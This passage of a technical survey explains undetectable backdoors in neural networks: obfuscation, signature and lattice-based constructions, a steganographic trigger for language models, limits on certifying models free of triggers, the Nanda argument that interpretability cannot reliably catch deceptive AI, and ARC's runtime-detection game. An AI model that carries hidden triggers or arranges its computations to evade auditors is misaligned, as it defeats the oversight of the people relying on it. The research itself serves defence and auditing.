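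The hardness assumption therefore holds only for faint signals. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) states it for θ much smaller than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of samples and k is at most √d. The evidence for it comes from the planted clique problem. A solver sees a random graph in which each pair of n nodes is joined with probability ½, and must decide whether a hidden group of k nodes, all joined to one another, has been added. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when k is well below √n, and an efficient detector for the faint signals would give such an algorithm.

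This guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage over guessing tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem allows an advantage that shrinks as slowly as 1/log d, and an auditor with many models from one supplier could accumulate that advantage across them.

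Both of these 2026 papers extend the sparse-PCA idea to pre-trained image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that the backdoored model resembles a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, while Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that covers networks from any training procedure, as long as the trainer obfuscates them before release. In the paper's setup, an honest trainer trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit (a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates), applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. The paper argues that a company might do this to protect its trade secrets and training data.

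Snoogle follows the same steps but adds a trigger condition to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The condition reads the least significant bits of the input as two strings, p and σ, and the remaining bits as a message w. It holds if

G(p) = G(s*) and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts.

G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Snoogle picks the string s* at random and keeps it secret, so the circuit contains G(s*) but not s*. When the condition holds, the circuit returns the output Snoogle chose. Otherwise it behaves like the honest circuit.

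The two circuits disagree on the triggers, so the obfuscation guarantee does not cover them directly. The proof instead compares each of them with a third circuit, which contains a truly random string r of 2λ bits where Snoogle's contains G(s*). G can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so r is almost certainly not one of them. With λ = 128, the chance that G can produce r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If no p satisfies G(p) = r, the condition never holds, and the third circuit agrees with the honest one everywhere. No efficient auditor can then tell those two apart after they are padded to the same size and obfuscated. No efficient auditor can tell the third circuit from Snoogle's either, because that would mean telling r from G(s*). An auditor who could separate Snoogle's network from an honest one would therefore have to break either the obfuscation or the generator.

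The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator because the proof requires a problem that is hard on randomly chosen instances, and recognising a generator's output is hard in this way. Kalavasis and colleagues consider replacing the generator with a logical formula that is satisfiable in the backdoored model and unsatisfiable in the honest one. No known efficient algorithm decides satisfiability for every formula, but an auditor needs to decide it only for the formula in this model, which may be easy.

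The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable because each trigger works only for the message that Snoogle signed. Otherwise, a customer who had received one trigger could copy p into any other input. The construction is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that the 2022 paper had left open for natural training procedures. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation but thought that applying it naively gave guarantees that were too weak.

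It is doubtful that this training procedure counts as natural. The honest network must itself be an obfuscated circuit written as a neural network, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes such models as contrived. If the bank had ordered an ordinary trained network, it would immediately be suspicious of an obfuscated one. An interpretability researcher would also fail to explain the honest network, so the backdoor is hidden among models that were already unreadable.

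Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no least significant bits, so they assume a steganographic function that can hide a string of bits in ordinary-looking text, for example as a pattern of typos, and read it back. If the hidden string satisfies the trigger condition, a second, malicious language model inside the network produces the output. They do not construct the steganographic function, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

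### Hiding from unlimited computation

An auditor with unlimited computation could detect any of these backdoors, for instance by trying every possible secret direction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, limits even that auditor, and it applies to networks with many layers. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers. m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
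- The remaining layers, taken together as a function g, roughly preserve distances. There are positive numbers α and β such that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each condition has precedents in machine learning, but the second is restrictive. Only the first layer may reduce the number of dimensions, because a later layer that did so would send some different inputs to the same output. This excludes a typical image classifier, which ends in a few category scores. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues used a model that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures.

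The planter controls only the draw of A. The planter picks a vector z of n random signs (+1 or −1) and then draws A from the normal distribution, conditional on every entry of Az being almost zero. The backdoor key is z. Adding it to any input barely changes the output, because

g(A(x + z)) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax).

An honest matrix already has such vectors. There are 2ⁿ possible sign vectors. For a given one, each of the m entries of Az typically has size about √n and falls within κ√n of zero with probability roughly κ. The expected number of sign vectors that meet this bound on all m entries is therefore about 2ⁿκᵐ, which reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m).

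The planted procedure produces each matrix with probability proportional to the number of such vectors it has. If every matrix had the same number, the honest and backdoored distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when m is much smaller than n, and deduce that the total variation distance between the two distributions is Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The same training procedure produces the later layers in both cases, so they cannot increase the distance.

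An outsider who has A knows that good vectors exist but cannot feasibly find one. Backdoor strength measures this advantage of the key holder:

strength = (smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs) ÷ (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all x).

M is the whole model. A strength above 1 means that someone with the key can produce closer outputs than any efficient algorithm can without it. If certain lattice problems are hard, the theorem guarantees a strength of about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α), where β/α is the distortion of the later layers.

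A network with a million inputs and 10,000 first-layer outputs has n/m = 100. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is √(1/100) = 0.1, and the strength, 2^(n/m), is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. An auditor who receives one model, with even odds that it is backdoored, can be right at most 55% of the time, however long they compute. Increasing n/m to 10,000 raises the strength to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but lowers the distance only to 0.01 and the auditor's best success rate to 50.5%.

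That distance is small but not negligible, so the backdoor does not meet the strict definition of statistical undetectability. The paper uses a looser definition, in which the distance only has to tend to zero. The backdoor is not white-box undetectable in the strict sense either, because Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test with an advantage of order √(m/n). The auditor sums the squares of the entries of A. For an honest matrix, this sum averages mn, but forcing Az to be almost zero removes one degree of freedom from each row and lowers the average by about m. In the example, the shortfall is 10,000 against a standard deviation of about 141,000, so testing one model reveals almost nothing. Across 800 independently produced models from the same supplier, the average shortfall would reach two standard errors.

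The guaranteed strength can also fall far below 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm), which is 100,000 here, leaves about 10²⁵. The theorem covers leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With the common slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100, leaving almost nothing after about a dozen layers. The proof also assumes that the weights can have as many digits as necessary. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven decimal digits, and by a rough estimate, rounding to that precision would leave a strength in the millions. These limits are inferred from the theorem and apply to its guarantee, not to what a planter might achieve.

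The clothing demonstration lies outside the range where the theorem is informative. Its first layer maps 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so n/m is about 3 and √(m/n) is 0.57. In separate tests on single matrices, Bogdanov and colleagues made Az much smaller than the theorem permits and measured strengths of around a billion against three simple search methods. Honestly generated matrices have no vector z that makes Az so small, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could tell the two kinds apart. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient auditors still could not, but if Az is extremely small, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL recovers the key.

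### Inputs that the model confuses

Unlike Snoogle's, this backdoor lets the key holder produce two distant inputs that the model treats as practically the same. In the example with a million inputs, z changes each coordinate of x by one unit, which moves x a distance of 1,000. A random change of that size would normally shift each first-layer output by about 1,000, but the planted change shifts it by about 10⁻²⁷.

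This could do harm in a system that has to notice differences, for example by making a search for matching images return a false match. But the key holder cannot choose the output. If the model would refuse a loan application, it will also refuse the altered one. The theorem does not show that anyone could hide a model's harmful response to a trigger from an auditor with unlimited computation, if the model otherwise behaves well. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals z to prove that they trained the model.

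### What outsiders can do without the key

The 2022 paper did not compare the key holder with an outsider who also looks for adversarial examples. In a footnote, Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that the Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below one, which means an outsider can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as good as those the key provides.

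The following argument is inferred from the cosine formula, since the footnote gives none, and it assumes that the output weights are fitted in the usual way. If an input moves by δ in a random direction, the correlation between a unit's old and new outputs is e^(−2π²‖δ‖²). For a move of length 1 that is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the new outputs are practically unrelated to the old ones, and their weighted sum should be about equally likely to be positive or negative. An outsider could therefore try a few random moves until the answer flips, and could confine them to any 100 coordinates. The sparse key in the earlier example also changes 100 coordinates, but it has length 20 rather than 1.

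Undetectability then implies that the same search succeeds about as often on honest Fourier-feature models. The theorem remains true, but the training procedure it covers is not robust, so a hidden key adds little because anyone can already fool the model without it.

The random ReLU network seems to have this problem too. The average of its units is roughly ‖x‖/√(2π), so anyone can raise it by scaling the input up. Adding 1.5x to an input x of length 1 raises the average to about 1.00, slightly more than the 0.94 from an equally long step in the secret direction. The obfuscation-based backdoor avoids this problem. Someone with the key can force a chosen output, but an outsider can exploit only the weaknesses the honest network already had.

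### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

The Fourier-feature and statistical constructions both rely on lattice assumptions, but in different ways. An efficient algorithm for the underlying lattice problems would make the Fourier-feature backdoor detectable. The two distributions in the statistical construction would remain close, since their closeness doesn't depend on any assumption. But the key holder could lose their advantage, because outsiders might then be able to find equally good vectors.

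The case for these assumptions goes back to learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A solver receives pairs (a, ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q), where a and the secret s are vectors of whole numbers modulo q and e is a small error, and must tell them from random pairs. As Collins and colleagues recount, Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for typical instances of LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Bruna and colleagues proved the same kind of result for CLWE. A later direct reduction from LWE to CLWE needs only the assumption that lattice problems are hard for classical computers.

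The statistical construction depends on the related problem of finding a non-zero vector x of small whole numbers for which Ax is tiny. For vectors with entries of −1, 0 and 1, the best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues knew of in July 2026 reaches a κ of about √(m/n), while solutions exist down to about 2^(−n/m). At n/m = 100, the algorithm reaches about 0.1, while solutions exist down to roughly 10⁻³⁰. The proof that this problem is hard also assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

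The same paper says that neural networks have not compromised any standardised cryptographic scheme and are not expected to. That expectation looks less safe after the AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme, and the December announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI of weaknesses in deployed cryptography. But neither result provides an efficient algorithm for LWE, and the announcement exempts the main post-quantum standards, which rest on problems closely related to LWE. In September, Collins and colleagues still described lattice problems as believed to be hard even for quantum computers.

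The planted clique assumption has less support than the LWE assumption. It concerns the problem's hardness on typical graphs, and no known result derives that hardness from the hardness of a worst-case problem, as Regev's result does for LWE. Researchers believe the assumption mainly because attempts to solve the problem have failed.

Indistinguishability obfuscation needs the most assumptions. Cryptographers have had constructions based on well-studied problems since 2021, but the ones Bogdanov and colleagues cited in July 2026 rely partly on bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography that a large quantum computer could break.

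## Why no efficient reading of the weights can certify the absence of triggers

A certifier reads a model and either declares it free of triggers or declines to give a verdict. A bank that buys a model from Snoogle might accept a certifier that clears only some clean models, instead of an auditor who can catch every backdoor. But if a backdoor is white-box undetectable, an efficient certifier that rarely passes backdoored models must also decline almost every honest one. This is true even though certification looks easier than detection, since a certifier can decline whenever it is unsure.

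### The argument

Let V be an efficient certifier, with V(M) = 1 if it passes the model M. Suppose that it wrongly passes backdoored models with probability at most η:

Pr[V(h̃) = 1] ≤ η.

V reads the weights and outputs 0 or 1 in polynomial time, so it is one of the auditors that the definition of white-box undetectability covers. Its pass rates on honest and backdoored models can therefore differ by no more than a negligible amount ν(n), which gives

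Pr[V(h) = 1] ≤ η + ν(n).

If η is 1%, V passes at most about 1% of honest models. If the bank asks for a more lenient certifier that passes 90% of honest models, that certifier also passes about 90% of backdoored ones. If one in a thousand models on the market has a backdoor, about one in a thousand certified models has one too.

The limit on certifiers is slightly looser for the statistically undetectable backdoor. In the earlier example with a million inputs, the total variation distance of 0.1 replaces ν(n). A certifier with η = 1% can then pass at most 11% of honest models, however much computation it uses. By this bound alone, a certificate might still be useful, since it could reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,000.

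The details of the construction give a tighter limit. Each first-layer matrix A that the planter produces has the honest probability density multiplied by N(A)/E[N(A)], where N(A) is the number of sign vectors that A sends almost to zero. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* bounds the variance of this ratio by about m/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two pass rates then differ by at most √(p(1 − p)m/n), where p is the pass rate for honest models. With m/n = 0.01 and η = 1%, p is at most 2.6%, so the chance of a backdoor falls only to about one in 2,600.

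Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point without quantifying it, calling undetectable backdoors for robust training algorithms a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. The version above, with an error rate η and a certifier that may decline, is an inference from their definitions.

They add that their reasoning covers any possible robust training algorithm. This is correct for a certifier that can only query the model, if one-way functions exist, because the signature construction works for every training procedure. For a certifier that reads the weights, it depends on whether the training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and some do not.

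### Interpretability as a certifier

Suppose a program trains a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, traces circuits, writes an explanation, scores it, and declares the model free of triggers if the explanation looks complete and harmless. The program takes weights and data and returns a verdict in polynomial time, so it is a certifier, and the inequality applies to it however faithful its explanations are on typical inputs. This application to interpretability is also an inference. It extends to people who read the explanations and decide for themselves, assuming they can't solve the lattice problems unaided.

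The same reasoning applies to every intermediate score. If explanations of backdoored models tended to be less faithful, or to need more features, an auditor could detect backdoors by setting a threshold on that score. So explanations of Snoogle's model must score as well as explanations of an honestly trained model.

Barez and colleagues describe a more familiar weakness, in which an analysis identifies one real causal pathway but misses others that contribute to the same behaviour. Even a complete explanation may not rule out a trigger, because in the random Fourier feature model a correct account of every hidden unit could still miss the secret direction.

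*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a general account of how hard such claims are to establish. A researcher can show that some circuit of at most k components is enough to produce a behaviour by exhibiting one, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. A network with 100 components has about four million sets of four or fewer. According to the paper, the difficulty of establishing a claim depends on the distance between the actual mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false. For the claim that a model has no triggers, a backdoored model can serve as that nearby mechanism, and no efficient test can distinguish the population of backdoored models from the population of clean ones.

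An auditor can try to find a backdoor by sampling typical inputs, by searching for a trigger, or by looking in the weights for signs of planting. Sampling fails because triggers are too rare, searching fails if triggers are as hard to produce as forged signatures, and reading the weights fails if the backdoor is white-box undetectable. These obstacles can occur separately, as the constructions from the last two sections show:

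| Backdoor | Sampling typical inputs | Searching for a trigger, given the weights | Looking for signs of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret checksum | Fails | Works | Works |
| Signature check | Fails | Fails | Can work |
| Random Fourier features | Fails | Works, but on honest models too | Fails |
| Obfuscated network | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Statistically undetectable | Fails | Fails | Almost always fails, even with unlimited computation |

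Better interpretability tools could therefore help against a signature check, which testing and adversarial search would both miss. They could not help an efficient auditor with the last three rows unless a cryptographic assumption or another premise failed.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to efficient auditors. Complete verifiers are programs that either find an input that breaks a specification or prove that none exists. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), they need exponential time in the worst case, so the argument doesn't prevent them from certifying a small network. Incomplete verifiers run in polynomial time by solving a looser version of the problem, and sometimes cannot reach a decision. They never certify a false claim, so they are certifiers with η = 0. If a training procedure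 has a white-box undetectable backdoor, incomplete verifiers would almost never certify that the honest networks it produces have no triggers.

The argument also assumes that the certifier sees only the weights and data. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their white-box backdoors remain undetectable even if the trainer reveals the random numbers used in training. In the Fourier-feature model, those numbers are the hidden-layer weights and phases, which the auditor already has. Knowing how the trainer drew them would be more useful. ARC suggests that information about the training process could make detection feasible, and points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the backdoor in ARC's own construction. The argument also doesn't cover a certifier who receives an explanation from the trainer.

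The honest and backdoored models must come from closely matched distributions. This condition is hard to meet for ordinary neural networks because, as Choudhary and colleagues observe, the weights of a pre-trained model have no known distribution to compare them against. Eggen and colleagues say that a full proof for trained networks would probably require a mathematical description of that distribution.

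For some training procedures, no white-box undetectable backdoor can exist. If an efficient certifier never passes a model with triggers but passes a substantial fraction of the honestly trained models from some procedure, the inequality shows that nobody can plant such a backdoor in that procedure's models.

If no layer of a network can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Suppose such a network approves a loan if its score is above zero. Changing an application by 0.1 then changes its score by at most 0.1, so an application that scores −0.3 can't gain approval through a change of that size. A certifier can use the weights to compute the most each layer can stretch distances, then multiply the results to get a bound that holds for every input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* cites work that trains networks under such limits,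 and notes that the limits constrain the model. Its own backdoor is compatible with them because it maps two distant inputs close together, and the certificate only limits how much the network can separate nearby inputs.

One proof that no certifier exists for one type of model assumes that lattice problems are hard. An efficient algorithm for those problems would remove that proof, but it would not give auditors a certifier for neural networks in general.

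### Honest models may have triggers already

The inequality holds whether or not honest models contain triggers. But if they do, a certifier is right not to pass them, and the argument shows only that nobody can certify the absence of triggers in models that have them. This possibility is the weakest point in applying the argument to real networks.

If any small change that flips a model's answer counts as a trigger, every useful classifier has triggers. When an application that the model approves is changed in small steps until the model refuses it, the answer must flip between two neighbouring applications. Robustness therefore has to be defined over a specified set of inputs, such as realistic applications that aren't borderline cases. The argument still works for such a set if honest models have no triggers near its members and the backdoor key produces a trigger near every member.

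Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a geometric reason to think that even this may be unattainable. For any nontrivial classifier in d dimensions, a random input usually lies within about √d of the boundary between the two answers. But a typical random vector also has a length of about √d, so a change of that size can alter the input beyond recognition. The backdoors in their paper need a change of only about d^ε for some small ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is 10 instead of 100. Geometry alone therefore does not guarantee that honest models have triggers as close as the planted ones.

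Trained networks may contain triggers that nobody planted. The blog post *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* argues that modern models are already full of adversarial inputs, in which case it hardly matters whether somebody has added another. This objection holds for the Fourier-feature construction, where anyone can fool even honestly trained models without a key, so a certifier would be right to refuse to certify nearly all of them.

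In Bogdanov and colleagues' statistically undetectable construction, honest models also contain pairs of inputs that they confuse. A certifier would not help the bank, because the bank already knows that such pairs exist. It would want to know whether anyone holds a key to them, and it can't learn that from the weights.

The obfuscation-based backdoor differs in that honest models can be free of triggers. Suppose the bank wants a guarantee that its model never approves a loan of more than $1 million, and an honest trainer adds a final step that refuses all larger loans. The model may still make mistakes on smaller loans, but no input can get a $2 million loan approved. If honest trainers obfuscate their networks before delivery, as Kalavasis and colleagues assume, Snoogle can insert a trigger condition that overrides the limit. An efficient certifier that rarely passes Snoogle's models must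 then also refuse nearly all the honest ones, even though they all obey the limit.

The argument applies fully to this example, which is an inference from their theorem. But before obfuscation, anyone could have confirmed the limit by reading the final step. Of the white-box constructions described so far, only this one clearly combines an undetectable backdoor with honest models that lack comparable triggers. No theorem yet establishes both properties for ordinary trained networks.

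### How this differs from NP-hardness

Another reason to doubt that anyone can efficiently verify neural networks is that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that produces a forbidden output is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof in *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* is short enough to follow in full. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For each variable x, the network computes

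−2σ(x − 1) + σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(−x − 1),

where σ is the ReLU function. This expression reaches its maximum of 1 only when x is 1 or −1, which stand for true and false. For each clause, the network subtracts a penalty of 1 if all three conditions fail and nothing if at least one holds. The total can reach n only if every variable is 1 or −1 and every clause holds. An algorithm that could tell whether any input brings the output up to n would therefore solve 3-SAT. A formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses needs only 820 hidden units.

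The problem stays hard for much simpler inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a network's output is at least ½ for every input, even if the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and no layer has more than four units. (A problem is coNP-complete if it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.)

These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient verifier fails on some network, but different verifiers may fail on different networks, and perhaps nobody would ever train any of them. White-box undetectability instead requires a single distribution from which a planter can draw models and on which every efficient auditor fails. Its proofs need cryptographic assumptions because nobody knows how to use P ≠ NP alone to generate problems that are hard on average.

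*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after small random changes to a network's weights. The proof encodes formulas with m clauses as ReLU networks. For each formula, either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them, so the network's highest output is at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. This result is a step from worst-case towards typical networks, but the network before the noise is still a worst case, and Soltanalian does not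 claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Finding explanations can be hard in the same sense. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied dozens of questions that researchers ask about circuits, such as whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a particular input. Many of these questions are NP-hard or harder, and keeping the network shallow does not generally help. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all inputs. Searching for one kind differs in complexity from searching for the other, and they think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments can fail elsewhere. They also found easier versions, such as looking for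 a circuit that may contain superfluous units but has at least one unit whose removal would break it.

The blog post on NP-hardness describes another problem that may be more relevant to deceptive alignment. In this problem, nobody plants a backdoor, but ordinary training produces some models with a trigger and some without, and an auditor must tell them apart. The post reports a conjecture that this is easy. Neither NP-hardness nor the theorems about planted backdoors would refute that conjecture, because neither concerns the models that ordinary training produces.

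### Claims that survive

Indistinguishability only prevents an efficient auditor from certifying claims that are true of honest models and false of backdoored ones. The auditor may still be able to certify any claim that is true of both. This is also an inference from the definition.

The most useful example is a bound on how often the model fails over a stated distribution of inputs. The bank can confirm the bound by sampling or, in favourable cases, with a compact proof. Snoogle's classifier can satisfy such a bound too, but the bound doesn't limit how often the classifier fails on applications from Snoogle's customers.

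Some claims about every input in a limited region can also still be certified. The bank could take one application and run the model with every age from 18 to 100, which takes 83 queries. If changing the age alone cannot produce a trigger, the result will be just as reassuring for a backdoored model as for an honest one, and correct for both. But if the region is large enough to contain the nearby trigger that the key would produce, the claim that the answer never changes there is false for the backdoored model. If that claim is true for honest models, the certifier argument applies again.

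In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, an auditor blocks a request after reading features related to cultivating a pathogen, but after a small paraphrase the dominant features relate to workplace culture. To bound such failures, Ladner and Althoff build a region that contains the model's internal representations of a sentence and its variants with synonyms. They then prove a limit on how far an interpretable replacement network can differ from the original layer anywhere in that region. Retraining the replacement network for one layer of GPT-2 lowered the proven limit by about 90%.

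The guarantee is still modest. Of the 20 most active features for the original sentence, the verifier could prove only two or three to remain among the most active across the region. Current verifiers also can't follow the region through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate region for each layer from the sentences they had.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a method for finding circuits will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This makes the explanation more stable but does not make it complete, and the paper warns against treating a certified circuit as a full account of the model's behaviour.

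An auditor can also establish that a particular component caused a particular output. If they happen to find evidence of a backdoor, such as a signature check, they can establish that it exists.

### Nanda's practical case

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion without using cryptography. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

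Part of his case is that the tools make errors. Networks can spread one concept across many neurons, sparse autoencoders miss some of what a model represents, and researchers have no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check their results against. He also suspects that models contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules as well as cleaner structure. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner part, but he isn't sure.

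Nanda's point about proving a negative is the closest parallel to the certifier argument. Researchers learn something when they find a circuit for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before the absence of one became convincing, and whether 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. He adds that a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

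Better tools could weaken most of Nanda's objections, whereas no efficient tool can overcome white-box undetectability as long as its premises hold. But his objections apply even if no one has planted a backdoor, and they apply to the language models that companies train, for which the theorems have not established undetectability.

Nanda does not think testing a model from the outside is reliable either. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, because even a weak signal is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Wiblin reports that in a later interview Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The one major exception to the pessimism of his 2025 essay is that he did not feel able to predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems as capable as human researchers worked on the problem.

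## Detecting a trigger when it arrives

The certifier argument applies to an auditor who must judge a model before anyone uses it. Once Snoogle's classifier is in service, the bank can also examine each incoming loan application. It can ask whether the model is misbehaving on that application and, if so, pass the application to a loan officer.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. It proves that a defender with unlimited computation wins almost every time if triggers are rare enough. An efficient defender can win for some kinds of model, but for others, under cryptographic assumptions, it can do no better than guess.

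### The game

The game uses a class F of functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Both players know the class. It proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
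4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender says which pair they have received.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw inputs from D and evaluate the function on them, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. If some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, then F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ.

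Real models output more than one bit, but ARC, where this work was done, suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time. Letting the attacker choose D and f is a worst-case assumption, since a defender may know little about either.

The attacker cannot choose the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could find two functions that agree on almost every input and choose an input where the functions differ as the trigger. Either function could then be the original and the other the backdoored version, so the defender would have no basis for deciding which was which.

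It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose every function in F returns 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose the f whose special input is x*, then choose an f* with a different special input at random. This would replace f's unusual output on x* with the usual 0. With or without the backdoor, the defender would receive a function with one randomly placed special input, along with an unrelated random input, so even a defender with unlimited computation could not tell the two cases apart.

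If the attacker has to choose f before learning the random trigger x*, then x* is almost never the special input of f. The attacker can then change the answer on x* only by making x* the special input of f*. The defender can catch this by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

The game would be too easy for the defender if the trigger were drawn after the attacker chose f*. The two functions disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so they would almost always agree on a random trigger, and the attacker would have no working backdoor.

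Snoogle's customers instead send applications that they have altered with the backdoor key, which are not random draws from the bank's usual applications. The guarantees of ARC's game therefore don't cover them, although some of its methods might still catch them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game where the attacker may choose particular inputs, notes that ARC's version is easier to defend in this respect.

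### VC dimension and rare triggers

Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels.

For example, the set of all rules that approve applicants whose income is above some threshold has VC dimension 1. These rules shatter any single applicant, since a low threshold approves that applicant and a high one refuses them, but they can't shatter two, because no threshold approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one. Rules that approve incomes between a chosen minimum and maximum have VC dimension 2. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

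Christiano and colleagues' main statistical theorem says that if F has VC dimension d, the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computation can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's confidence therefore tends to 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The proof also supplies constants. Some method fails with probability at most 15dε, and no method can reduce the probability of failure below (d − 1)ε/2 while that figure is under one half.

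Ordinary testing tends to miss rare triggers, but their rarity helps the defender here. If f* may differ from f on only one input in a billion, the attacker needs a class flexible enough to contain a function with such a small exception. When the VC dimension is low compared with 1/ε, few functions in the class can have an exception at a randomly chosen place, and those that do are unusual in ways the defender can exploit.

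A simple attack sets a lower limit on how often the defender fails. The attacker takes a set of d inputs that the class shatters and arranges D so that d − 1 of them each appear with probability ε and the last has the remaining probability. They choose an f that labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of these, they choose an f* that flips its label and keeps the others, which is possible because the class shatters the set. The labels of f* are then just as random as those of f, so the defender can only guess. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the trigger is a rare input on 99.9% of draws, and no defender can do noticeably better than chance. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is a rare input on about 0.1% of draws, so the defender loses only 0.05% of games this way.

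### Learning the function again

A defender who knew the original function's output on the input they received could easily detect a trigger by checking whether the function they have gives a different output. But the defender may never see the original function, so they have to reconstruct its output from the function they have.

Christiano and colleagues do this by learning the function again from a limited number of samples, repeating the process and taking a vote. Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. The method works as follows:

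1. Draw 1/(5ε) = 200,000 inputs from D and label them with the function received.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the input under suspicion. A 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an average error rate of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%.
3. Repeat with fresh samples many times.
4. Flag the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer that the function actually gives.

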